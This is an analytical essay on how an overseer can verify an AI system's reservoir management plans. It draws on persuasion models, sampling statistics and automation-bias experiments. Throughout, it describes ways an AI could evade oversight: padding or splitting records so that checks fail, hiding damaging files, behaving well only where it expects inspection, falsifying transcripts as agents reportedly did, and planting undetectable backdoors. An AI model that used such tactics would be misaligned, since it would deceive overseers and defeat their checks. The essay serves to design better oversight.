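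Suppose the official expects a reservoir plan to be worth 4, but one large release might turn out 10 worse than she expects. If she studies that release and finds the problem, she refuses the plan. If the AI instead divides the release into twenty smaller ones, each of which might turn out 0.5 worse than she expects, studying two of them can lower her estimate by at most 1, so she approves the plan whatever she finds.

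This depends on Persson's assumption that seeing one component reveals nothing about the others, which often fails for physical systems. If all twenty releases pass through the same cracked dam, an official who discovers the crack while studying one release learns about all twenty. Splitting works best where the parts can fail separately, or where the official doesn't know that they share a weakness.

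### When the official can look for herself

A right of access can constrain the supplier if it lets the official gather evidence that the supplier didn't prepare. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), the receiver sees what the sender discloses and can then learn more on her own, with an effort that grows with the uncertainty she removes. There is always an equilibrium in which she never investigates further, because the sender can disclose anything she would otherwise have looked up. But her ability to investigate still constrains the sender, who does no better, and often worse, when investigating takes her less effort.

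She doesn't necessarily gain what the sender loses. If there are two states and two actions, and the sender benefits from persuasion, making evidence easier to get never leaves her worse off, except in some cases where the sender is indifferent. With a third action, it can leave her worse off. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example that fits the reservoirs with a little relabelling.

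There is a 10% chance of a flood. A normal release schedule is worth 0.9 to the official if no flood comes and nothing if one does. An emergency drawdown is worth 1.5 in a flood and nothing otherwise. A compromise is worth 0.7 either way. The supplier gains 4 from a drawdown when no flood comes, 0.9 from the compromise and nothing from the normal schedule.

If the official has no evidence of her own, the supplier designs a forecast that sometimes puts the chance of a flood at 47%, just enough for her to order the drawdown. In the other 79% of cases, the forecast rules a flood out. Her average payoff is 0.86. If she can investigate for herself, with effort worth 1.5 per nat, a forecast of 47% would lead her to check. To get a drawdown without a check, the supplier would need a forecast of 59%, which it can honestly give too rarely for this to be worthwhile. It therefore aims for the compromise,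 with a forecast of 28%, and she gets a clear "no flood" in only 64% of cases. Her right of access lowers her average payoff to 0.83 and the supplier's from 0.46 to 0.33, even though she never uses it.

If investigating were free, she would learn everything and get 0.96, so access hurts her when its cost is intermediate. Matysková and Montes find a similar pattern when the receiver reacts to news more drastically than the sender would like. The sender holds back information to keep the receiver from extreme actions, and holds back more as the receiver's own evidence gets cheaper, until it is so cheap that the sender discloses everything. An overseer who can shut a system down might be in the receiver's position with an AI that considers shutdown excessive. The result is more encouraging for an official who faces a single yes-or-no question and can only approve or block.

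A rival supplier can also help. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), two senders each want the receiver to choose them, and full disclosure by both is an equilibrium. If one sender withholds something, the receiver can compensate by learning more about the other from information she had left unused. This fails with a single sender. The ministry shouldn't necessarily invite as many proposals as possible, though. In the part of Persson's paper that deals with many experts, easy entry brings in so many poor proposals that the reader stops screening them.

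### An AI that writes its own record

Several of these assumptions fit an AI system better than they fit a bank. Persson's results are strongest as the effort of producing another page or component approaches zero, and an AI system needs almost none. It can also lengthen the record without planning to hide anything, just by taking thousands of steps. Because it can choose how to structure its work, it can make a plan or program complicated before anyone asks for a record of it.

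An AI may also have more information than Persson's expert, who doesn't know whether the relevant aspect will look good or bad to the consumer. A system that has read the inspection report can identify which files to hide from the official. If it padded only those, length would soon become a warning sign, and the official could start with the longest files. To avoid this, the system would have to pad every file.

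The assumption that the supplier is honest is harder to apply to AI. The expert in Persson's model can bury a fact but can't falsify it, whereas METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents had partly falsified some transcripts. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of AI model can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find, even with full access to the weights. Models that assume a truthful sender therefore probably understate what a hostile AI system could do.

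These models may overstate the danger from an ordinary data supplier. Each assumes a sender who wants approval and chooses what to disclose in order to get it, and none is evidence that any AI system behaves this way. Training a system on whether officials approve its orders could favour reports that win approval, even if the system plans nothing, but this is a conjecture that the economic models can't settle.

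In Bloedel and Segal's model, the sender commits to a rule that the receiver knows, but the official has never seen the AI's rule for writing reports. She has to infer it from orders whose outcomes she later learns, and a new version of the system may follow a different rule. Bloedel and Segal find that without commitment, even a sender who shares the receiver's aims can convey at most whether approving is better than refusing, because the sender gains by exaggerating to an inattentive receiver. So even a well-meaning AI may need some outside constraint on how it reports.

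### Limits on format and volume

The overseer can impose that constraint because she has the authority to refuse any file that doesn't meet her rules. Persson similarly recommends limiting the information that reaches consumers, prescribing its format as well as its content, and regulating the product itself where complexity is the problem. Format matters even when the content stays the same because a sender can sometimes gain by making its language simpler or more complicated, as Bloedel notes.

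In the flooding example, a limit of ten documents reduces the search to 0.55, and the official starts reading again. A rule that puts the inspection report on top reduces it to 0.1. But a limit on its own lets the AI choose the ten documents, and it might leave the report out. A list of required documents prevents that only for hazards that someone anticipated. Persson describes this as a choice between "comprehensiveness and comprehensibility". The ministry can ease the tradeoff by keeping the full archive available along with the short file, so that the official can pull any documents she chooses.

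Complexity is harder to limit. The ministry could refuse any plan with more than five releases, but a plan with forty may generate more power at less risk of flooding. The ministry could instead ask for the best five-release plan alongside the complicated one and compare their value. But if the same AI draws up both, it can make the simple plan look worse than it needs to, and the official would need plans from another source to find out.

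## Models of partial checking

A right to open any document in the archive can help the official even if she opens very few. The AI system has no information about which claim she will check when it writes its briefing, so the prospect of one check can discourage false claims even about things she never checks. Economists have worked out how strong this effect is when a speaker knows several facts and a listener can verify only one. Their results are the strongest theoretical case for access to raw data, but they depend heavily on the speaker's goals and on what the speaker loses if caught lying.

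### Checking one fact out of two

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request whatever the facts are. Two facts determine whether the listener should accept. The speaker knows both and can say anything about them, but the listener can check only one. She commits in advance to a rule for responding to each possible claim, chosen to make wrong decisions as rare as possible. She can punish a lie only by refusing the request.

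In one of their examples, each of two facts has a value from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the listener should accept if the values add up to at least 7. The values could be condition scores for the two dams that a release plan relies on, where the official has time to inspect only one. If she refuses every plan, she is wrong in 10 of the 25 cases. If she always inspects the same dam and approves when it scores 4 or more, she is wrong in 6. She does best by asking the AI to name a dam that scores 5, inspecting that dam, and approving only if it does score 5. She is then wrong in 5 cases. She refuses the three good plans with scores of 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and she approves the two bad plans that pair a 5 with a 1.

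No rule does better. The AI can give the description "4 and 4" to the good plan that scores 4 and 4, and also to two bad plans, one scoring 4 and 1 and the other 1 and 4. If the official refuses plans with that description, she wrongly rejects the good one. If she inspects the first dam, she accepts the plan scoring 4 and 1, and if she inspects the second, she accepts the plan scoring 1 and 4. Choosing at random doesn't reduce the total probability of error across the three plans. The 25 combinations contain five such trios with no plan in common, so she must make at least five mistakes.

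Listening to the AI therefore saves her only one mistake in 25 cases. The gain is larger when the values can be any number between 0 and 1 and must add up to at least 1. Mistakes then fall from a quarter of cases to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that a listener who can check one of two facts never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. If at most a third of requests deserve acceptance, she can refuse them all. Otherwise she can check one claim at random, which lets through at most half of the bad requests. A listener who can't check anything may be wrong half the time.

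Sometimes the official has to choose the check at random. For example, an AI might ask to recalibrate two gauges on one reservoir, each with ten equally likely readings. The request is justified only if the gauges disagree, so she can't judge it from either reading alone. If she always checks the first gauge, the AI can report that reading truthfully and lie about the other. If she asks for both readings and then tosses a coin to decide which to check, she catches half of the lies and is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, compared with 9 under the best rule without a coin. With two facts, a fair coin always provides enough randomness. She also has no reason to abandon the best rule after hearing the AI's claim, so nobody has to force her to follow it.

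### When one check reveals everything

In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) ask when a receiver can learn all the facts from a single check. The sender's payoff depends on what the receiver ends up believing. In their opening example, a job candidate with two skills wants the employer to believe that their sum is high.

The same method works for dams if the AI's payoff is the total condition score that the official believes. Suppose two dams have true scores of 6 and 2. She asks the AI to set her chances of inspecting each dam in proportion to its score, so an honest AI answers 75% and 25%. If she inspects the first dam and finds a 6, she uses the three-to-one ratio to infer a 2 for the second. If she inspects the second and finds a 2, she infers a 6 for the first. An AI that asked for equal chances would make her infer equal scores, for a total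 of 12 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is 8, the true total, so the AI gains nothing by misleading her.

With more dams, she can ask for a score for each and inspect one, again chosen with probability proportional to its reported score. Suppose 39 dams score 5 and one scores 0, but the AI reports 5 for all 40. The reported total is then 200 instead of 195. She has a 1 in 40 chance of inspecting the bad dam, in which case she stops believing any of the scores and the AI gets nothing. On average the AI gets 39/40 of 200, which is 195, the same as if it had reported honestly.

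This result requires her to know V, because the chances of inspection depend on what the AI gains from each belief. Unlike in the attention models, she doesn't need to know how common bad dams are.

Whether one check is enough also depends on how V combines the facts. A payoff is submodular if, for any two combinations of scores a and a′,

V(a ∨ a′) + V(a ∧ a′) ≤ V(a) + V(a′)

where a ∨ a′ takes the higher score for each dam and a ∧ a′ takes the lower. If there are two dams and each scores 0 (bad) or 1 (sound), the condition comes down to

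V(1,1) + V(0,0) ≤ V(1,0) + V(0,1)

This means that making one dam sound adds no more to the AI's payoff when the other dam is sound than when it is bad. A supermodular payoff satisfies the reverse inequality. It is strictly supermodular if the left side is always larger, except for pairs in which one combination is at least as good as the other for every dam.

| The AI's payoff | Neither dam sound | One sound | Both sound | Kind of payoff | Can one check reveal both scores? |
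|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two scores | 0 | 1 | 1 | Submodular | Yes |
| Sum of the scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | Both, with equality | Yes |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | Strictly supermodular | No |

Carroll and Egorov prove that one check can reveal everything whenever V is submodular, but never when V is strictly supermodular. For example, when V is the product, an AI with only one sound dam gets nothing by telling the truth, so it will claim that both are sound if there is any chance of getting away with it. To deter this lie, the official must be certain to inspect the bad dam. Because the AI makes the same claim whichever dam is bad, she would have to inspect both every time, which she can't do with one inspection.

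Safety decisions often resemble the product. A large release down a chain of dams is safe only if every dam holds, so a single sound dam is worth nothing to an AI that wants approval. A yes-or-no decision causes the same difficulty even when the scores are added together. With a pass mark of 7, two scores of 4 win approval, but a 4 and a zero do not. Full learning is impossible whenever a combination is worth more to the sender than its parts are separately. The official might therefore learn more from an AI whose developers reward it in proportion to the quality of each dam than from one rewarded for approvals.

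The official must also respond harshly to a lie for honesty to be the AI's best choice. If she only corrects the bad dam's score and still believes the other 39, the AI gets 195 when she catches the lie and 200 when she doesn't, so it does better by lying. But if inspections can be slightly inaccurate, she will sometimes treat an honest AI as a liar. Carroll and Egorov note that rules which compare a report with the exact value fail when the check is noisy. Even so, in an example with a little noise, letting the sender set the chances of inspection still reveals the facts almost perfectly.

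Insisting on proof can also block useful information. In *The Limits of Verifiability*, Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026) model a sender who knows more than the evidence can prove. Tying claims to evidence helps when the sender's and receiver's interests are far apart, but hinders communication when their interests are close, because the sender can't explain that a piece of evidence is misleading. An AI that has good reason to think a gauge is faulty should be able to say so without proof, at least if the official has grounds to think it shares her aims.

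### Who chooses the check

In practice, the official may look where the AI points. Ball and Gao study this in *Checking Cheap Talk* (2025), using a seller and a buyer who hasn't committed to any rule. The product has several features, each good or bad, and the buyer can check one. The seller names the product's best features without saying whether they are good. The buyer checks one of those at random and buys if it is good.

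Suppose a plan relies on four dams, and the number of sound ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Approving the plan is worth 1 to the official for each sound dam, minus a fixed 1⅔. If she inspects a dam at random and approves the plan when that dam is sound, she approves half of all plans. If the AI names the best dam and she inspects that one, she approves 80%, because every plan with at least one sound dam passes. These include all the plans with exactly one sound dam, on which she loses ⅔, whereas a random inspection would have stopped three-quarters of them. She also approves more good plans, and with these payoffs the two effects cancel out, so on average she does no better than with a random inspection.

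If the fixed cost is a little lower, the AI's guidance benefits the official. If it is higher, she would rather check a dam the AI didn't name, so the AI has to name two or three dams to keep her following its advice. She can always ignore the advice and inspect at random, which limits how much the advice can hurt her. Ball and Gao find similar equilibria when the buyer can check several features.

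In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's game in a laboratory with 540 students. The sender saw two cards numbered 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. In the main version, the receiver earned a point for accepting a hand that totalled at least 11 or refusing a lower one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Some receivers saw neither card, some chose one card to check, and some saw a card that the sender chose. The students played 30 rounds, changing partners after each one.

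With no check, receivers decided correctly 52% of the time, less than the 56% they could have got by refusing every hand. They were right 78% of the time when they chose which card to check and 77% when the sender chose it. The best equilibrium in theory gives 81%, so access to one card produced most of the predicted gain. Senders were still not very honest, truthfully reporting only about a fifth of their bad hands, compared with 12% without a check.

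Receivers could have used their check better. They looked at the higher claim only about 65% of the time, although senders with one strong card mostly told the truth about it and exaggerated the other. In an earlier version of the study, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) calculated how various rules would have performed against senders' actual claims.

| Receiver's rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
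| Refuse every hand | 56% |
| Check a random card, ignore the claims, accept 6 or more | 75% |
| Check a random card, accept if the claims total 11 or more and the checked one is true | 79% |
| Check the higher claim, accept on the same conditions | 83% |
| As above, but accept only if the checked card is also 7 or more | 85% |

The last rule is one that Glazer and Rubinstein's theory recommends. It is simple enough to print on a card, and it did better than receivers did on their own, which suggests that an overseer with a right to check should also get instructions for using that right.

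Who picked the card made almost no difference, but probably only because there were two cards. If senders held forty cards and showed the best one, that card would be a 9 in 99% of hands, and the receiver would learn almost nothing from it. Glazer and Rubinstein find that choosing at random helps even with three facts. If a plan needs two sound dams out of three, the official does best by having the AI name two that it says are sound and tossing a coin to decide which to inspect. On average she is wrong in 1.5 of the 8 possible cases, compared with 2 under the best rule without a coin.

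Easier checking could also change what a supplier discloses. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, model a sender who addresses a large audience whose members can each pay to find out the truth. They argue that when fact-checking gets cheaper, the sender makes its public message vaguer, because bold claims attract scrutiny. If that were right, opening the raw data to everyone could leave the people who don't check it worse informed.

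The argument is shaky, though. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's formula for the sender's payoff, full disclosure is best for the sender whatever the cost of checking, so a wish to avoid scrutiny can't by itself explain a vaguer message. The result must come from their limits on what the sender can credibly commit to say. Lukyanov and Safaryan call the effect on informativeness ambiguous when the sender can only disclose hard evidence or stay silent. Matysková and Montes give better evidence that the ability to check can lead to vaguer messages. In their example, a right to investigate leads the supplier to send a vaguer flood forecast.

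### Sampling a large archive

An official can estimate how many of an archive's million records are bad by reading a small random sample. If 1% of the records are bad, the chance that 300 records drawn at random are all good is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An official who reads 300 and finds no fault can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. In general, an official who finds no fault in n records can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The size of the archive hardly matters, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for ten million records as for ten thousand.

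A rule that makes her read 300 orders at random would protect her from the worst mistake in the attention models, where she reads nothing because she believes 1 order in 1,000 is bad when the true rate is 1 in 50. At that rate, the 300 orders have a 99.8% chance of including at least one bad one. She still has to recognise it, and people sometimes look at a reading without taking it in. If she notices only half of the bad records she reads, she needs about 600 clean ones to reach the conclusion that 300 would otherwise support.

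Sampling fails when the danger lies in a few records. If 5 records in a million are bad and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random, she has about a 0.5% chance of finding at least one bad record. She would have to read about 129,000 for an even chance and about 451,000 for a 95% chance. From the sample of 1,000, she would be right to conclude that bad records are rare. But one of the five might be the command that switched off a flood alarm, and the rarity of bad records doesn't reduce the harm from that command.

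Partial checking can also miss faults that occur close together. Suppose the million records are divided into 1,000 files of equal size, and 1,000 records are bad. If she reads 1,000 records chosen at random from the whole archive, she has about a 63% chance of finding a fault, wherever the faults are. If she reads one whole file instead, her chance is still about 63% when the faults are scattered, but only 0.1% when they all come from the same night at the same dam and are in one file. Reading scattered records is safer, but a single log line may make no sense without the lines around it.

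She can do much better if she knows where to look. If all five bad records are among the 2,000 that concern gates and alarms, reading half of those at random gives her a 97% chance of finding at least one. But somebody has to identify the 2,000, and if the AI that wrote the plan also labels the records, it can leave the bad ones out of that group, just as it could have left them out of the briefing. A sensible reading list would include some records picked for their importance and some drawn from the whole archive, labelled or not.

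In principle, a large enough penalty can deter lying even when the chance of detection is low. If a person reads 1,000 of a million records, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading a single false one, so the penalty must be about 1,000 times the gain from the lie. The necessary penalty is far smaller in Carroll and Egorov's scheme, because with forty dams she has a 1 in 40 chance of inspecting the bad one.

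The threat of a penalty works only against someone who anticipates it and changes course to avoid it. It won't prevent an honest error, because an AI that misreads a gauge hasn't weighed the consequences. Nor will it deter a system whose training gave it no tendency to avoid what the official calls a penalty. Taking an AI out of service may stop further harm, but it deters only if the system's behaviour depends on that prospect. An AI that can tell which records the official will read can also behave well in those and ignore the threat everywhere else. Fining the developer is more promising, because companies respond to costs, but the developer then has the same trouble finding five bad records in a million.

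### Programs that check everything

Software can sometimes check everything instead of a sample, most clearly in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI models write proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. The reader has to trust that program, but not whoever wrote the proof. Even a proof too long for any person to read gets a complete check.

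Even when a proof passes, a human must still read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, because the proof checker can't establish that the formal statement means what the paper's title says. In Lean, for instance, any number divided by zero equals zero by convention, so a formula containing division can be true in cases where a textbook would call it undefined. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes every theorem about the things it defines true but useless. Reading a page of definitions is still far less work than reading a hundred pages of proof, and the author can't hide an error in the unread proof because the program checks it.

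This kind of check suits an overseer with little time well. It works because the question can be stated formally and the proof contains everything that is relevant to the answer. Parts of the official's job meet both conditions. For each of the 10,000 orders, a program can confirm that the release schedule never takes a reservoir above its limit, given the forecast inflows. She would then have to read only the limits, the inflows and the rule the program applied.

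Most of her questions are of a different kind. Whether the inflow forecast is any good depends on the weather, and whether the dam is sound depends on the concrete, so no calculation on the files can settle either question if the measurements are wrong or missing. Whether the briefing left out anything important is a question about the files, but nobody has a formal definition of "important" that a program could apply. Writing one would mean deciding in advance what matters in every case, which is much of the judgement the ministry employs her to exercise.

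Programs are most useful to her for finding rare faults that someone can describe. A search for commands that switch off an alarm covers all million records. If the five bad records contain such commands and the log is complete, the search finds all five, whereas her random sample had a 0.5% chance of finding one. Someone still has to read the records to find faults that nobody has thought to describe.

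## Experiments with operators who can check the raw readings

A person who opens a bad record may still not notice that it is bad. Psychologists have studied this by giving people an automated judgement and access to the readings behind it. They made the judgement wrong at some point and logged what each person opened before deciding. Because participants could check the judgement and disagree with it, these experiments test the case for raw data more directly than any economic model does.

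Most of these experiments were designed to measure automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The bias can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong automated recommendation, or an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. One would expect a cross-check, which compares the recommendation with the raw data behind it, to prevent commission errors.

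### Opening a reading without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. The student then had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. Tank levels, gas flows and history graphs were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four of these readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses, but for the hardest faults the student also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded.

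Three groups of 14 students had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred. In one group the aid did nothing more, in another it also listed the steps to take, and in the third it carried them out once the student agreed. A fourth group of 14 worked without an aid. Everyone had passed a test on the faults and how to identify them. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid displayed a wrong one.

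Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error, and the other seven had skipped at least one. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so people with this training could understand the readings on their own.

The logged time students spent on each reading may explain what happened to those 11. Students who caught the error spent longer than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. In their view, these students still followed the checking routine from their training but had stopped paying attention to what the readings showed.

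The aid was still useful on average. Over the 19 faults that occurred while it was running, students with the aid were correct about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without it. The average doesn't show how much worse students did on the one fault where the aid was wrong.

In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated version of the aid, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They asked which readings the student had opened and how the critical ones compared. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow on their screens had been much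 lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he gave no clear reason.

Knowingly discounting the evidence was therefore the least common cause of error. Making the readings easier to open might have helped the six students who checked only some of them, but not the other five, who had already opened every reading.

The error rates are imprecise because the samples are small. The most automated version of the aid misled 5 of 14 students in the first experiment but only 3 of 22 in the second, after about the same number of correct diagnoses in each.

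### Having seen the aid fail

Half of the 88 students saw the aid display one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again, 2 of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Those who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% in the other group. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept working, but they did not check less. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference.

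However, the lesson people learn from a failure can be narrow. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 23 students used an earlier version of the life-support task. During training, about half of them experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. The first time the aid missed a fault after training, 18% of the students who had experienced such misses overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. The others learned the same lesson from that miss, and only 22% of them overlooked the next fault the aid missed.

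None of this made the students more careful about diagnoses. When the aid finally displayed a wrong one, 74% of them accepted it, and the rate was nearly equal in the two groups. About a fifth of the students who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to check it. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid reported no fault. An official who once caught an AI system misreading a gauge might likewise keep checking its gauge readings but never look for an inspection report that it left out.

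Other research suggests that training is less effective. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among the countermeasures that have had little success, along with prompts to check and teaching people about the bias. The drop from 9 errors to 2 is better than these findings would suggest, but the second failure came within about two hours of the first, and none of these experiments tested whether people stay alert over a year.

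### Alarms that people can check

Access to raw data worked much better in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), a set of four experiments with 256 participants. They played chemical plant operators who ordered supplies, a task that took some mental arithmetic, while an automated system inspected containers. The system showed a red light as an alarm for containers it classed as faulty and a green light for the rest. It caught 80% of the faulty containers but raised an alarm for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty to create five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were right. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the actual figures for their group.

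In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When 10% of alarms were right, participants acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the session. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were right, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of alarms.

In the second experiment, participants could call up a heat image that always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not place orders. Participants in the groups with the least reliable alarms now checked almost all of them, and nobody in the groups whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time ignored more than nine in ten. The 10% group made the correct decision 98% of the time.

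| Experiment | Participants | Time per check | Other tasks | Commonest response when 10% of alarms were right | Commonest response when 90% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore | Obey |
| Second | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Obey |
| Third | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Obey |
| Fourth | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Obey |

Participants checked even when the points they could gain hardly justified it. A correct decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. In the 10% group, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm, and about 4 of those 42 were faulty. Checking every alarm rather than ignoring them all would therefore correct about 4 decisions, a gain of roughly 17 points. But in the three groups with the least reliable alarms, participants who could check placed about 14 fewer orders on average than those who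 couldn't, which lost them 21 points. Someone who weighed the attention required against the benefit, as in the rational inattention models, would probably have checked less.

Making the check longer had little effect on how people responded to alarms, but giving them more to do had a large effect. In the fourth experiment, they also had to exchange coolant in the plant's tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. The group for whom 10% of alarms were right now ignored most alarms, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90% of them. The group for whom 70% were right obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only in the groups for whom 30% or 50% were right.

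The green lights resemble ordinary oversight more closely than the alarms do, because most of what an official receives from an AI system is a report that all is well. When 2% of the containers with a green light were faulty, participants in the second experiment checked practically none of them. When 7% were faulty, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% when they also had the extra task. Busy participants therefore missed most of the faults that the system had failed to detect, even though they had full access to the data and an accurate idea of the error rate.

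### Checking before disobeying

Ignoring every alarm when 10% are right leads to the same error rate, 10%, as obeying every alarm when 90% are right. Yet people checked the alarms when 10% were right and mostly obeyed them when 90% were right. As a result, in the second experiment, the 10% group made the correct decision about 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for the 90% group.

One explanation is that missing a fault in a chemical plant seems more dangerous than reworking a good container. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested this with a low-risk monitoring task and called the system an "assistant system" instead of an alarm. Its cues were right either 90% or 10% of the time. Participants again put a lot of effort into checking the cues that were usually wrong but not those that were usually right, in almost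 the same pattern as in the chemical plant. Günzler and Manzey attribute this to a general commission bias, in which people tolerate some doubt when they go along with a system but not when they contradict it.

In *Asymmetric Effects of False Positive and False Negative Indications* (2016), raising the perceived risk led people to re-check more often with every alarm system. Part of the asymmetry may also have a simpler cause, since a system that is wrong nine times in ten looks broken and people check it more closely.

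Whatever its cause, this tendency works against an overseer of a reliable AI system. The official is inclined to approve most of the system's release orders, which means going along with it, so she will probably use her right to open the files mainly when she is already thinking of refusing. The same may be true of people who approve requests from AI agents.

### Medication alerts

Doctors who prescribe by computer often see automatic warnings about dangerous medicines, and they can look up a medicine before deciding. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) gave prescribing cases to 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Each case described a patient and listed three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which would be dangerous for that patient. The software warned about the dangerous medicine in some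 cases, missed it and flagged a safe one in others, and gave no alerts in the rest. The students could easily open a drug reference and had no time limit. They knew that alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

Students who opened the relevant entry made fewer errors, but still made many. After reading the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% withheld the safe medicine anyway. When the software missed the dangerous medicine, 46% of those who opened its entry still prescribed it.

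Automation bias explains only part of this. Without any alerts, 35% of the students who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine still prescribed it. In the life-support task, only 1 student in 14 made a mistake without an aid. The medical students had to check a page of text against a patient's history, and many seem to have found that hard with or without an alert.

The alerts also reduced reading. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who avoided errors had spent a larger share of their time reading, and Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. But they didn't assign reading times at random, and careful students may both read longer and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

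### Why access helped in some experiments and not in others

The experiments differ most in how much work remained after people opened the data. In the alarm task, the heat image showed the answer outright, so the alarm experiments in effect tested whether people would look. The life-support students had to relate several readings to one another, and the medical students had to interpret prose, so those experiments also tested whether people understood what they saw. The good results with alarms support giving an overseer raw data in a form that lets her answer her question at a glance, which few inspection reports do.

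Participants' expectations also mattered. The alarms were wrong often enough for participants to notice, and the researchers had told them the error rate. The life-support aid had been right 18 times in a row before it failed, and its users had received only a general warning.

The effort of checking has a less consistent effect. In the first life-support experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the hardest, they completed 91% of the necessary steps, and students with the most automated aid tended to skip the adjustments that would have settled the diagnosis. Operators checked alarms almost as often when a check took fourteen seconds as when it took eight. Outside the laboratory, much smaller obstacles seem to deter people from checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of AI chatbots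 hovered over or clicked on the sources for an answer less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the most engaged users, and they clicked about 12% of the time. Most users were still satisfied with the answers. Unlike the chatbot users, the plant operators earned points for catching errors.

People also seem more likely to check evidence when they can open it beside the AI's verdict. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), who judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, could do this instead of following a link to another site. They used the evidence and judged the AI's output successfully, whatever kind of explanation came with it. The paper contrasts this with click rates of about 7% in earlier work on health questions, and suggests that easy access and the fact-checking setting both helped.

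Disagreeing with an AI can also take effort, even when checking the raw data takes none. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures extracted by an AI system against the tables in companies' reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to enter the correct value for any figure they flagged. That extra step made people less likely to correct the AI's errors, as did a favourable attitude to AI. If the official can approve an order with one click but has to write a memo to refuse it, better access to the gauge readings will not remove the pressure to approve.

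Competing tasks probably reduce checking most consistently. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people monitor automation poorly while doing other work by hand, and the fourth alarm experiment is consistent with this. The evidence on time pressure is weaker. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who work with AI, the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

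### Experiments with AI advice

Recent experiments have replaced control-room aids with real or simulated AI advice, and people still follow wrong advice when the evidence is in front of them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples made up of dark and light cells. Without help, they misjudged samples with 60% dark cells 4% of the time. With wrong AI advice, they misjudged about a third of them, although they could see every cell without having to open anything. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes made little difference, with 32% errors among those warned and 35% among the others. In a later phase the difference was larger, with 15% errors among those warned and 24% among the others.

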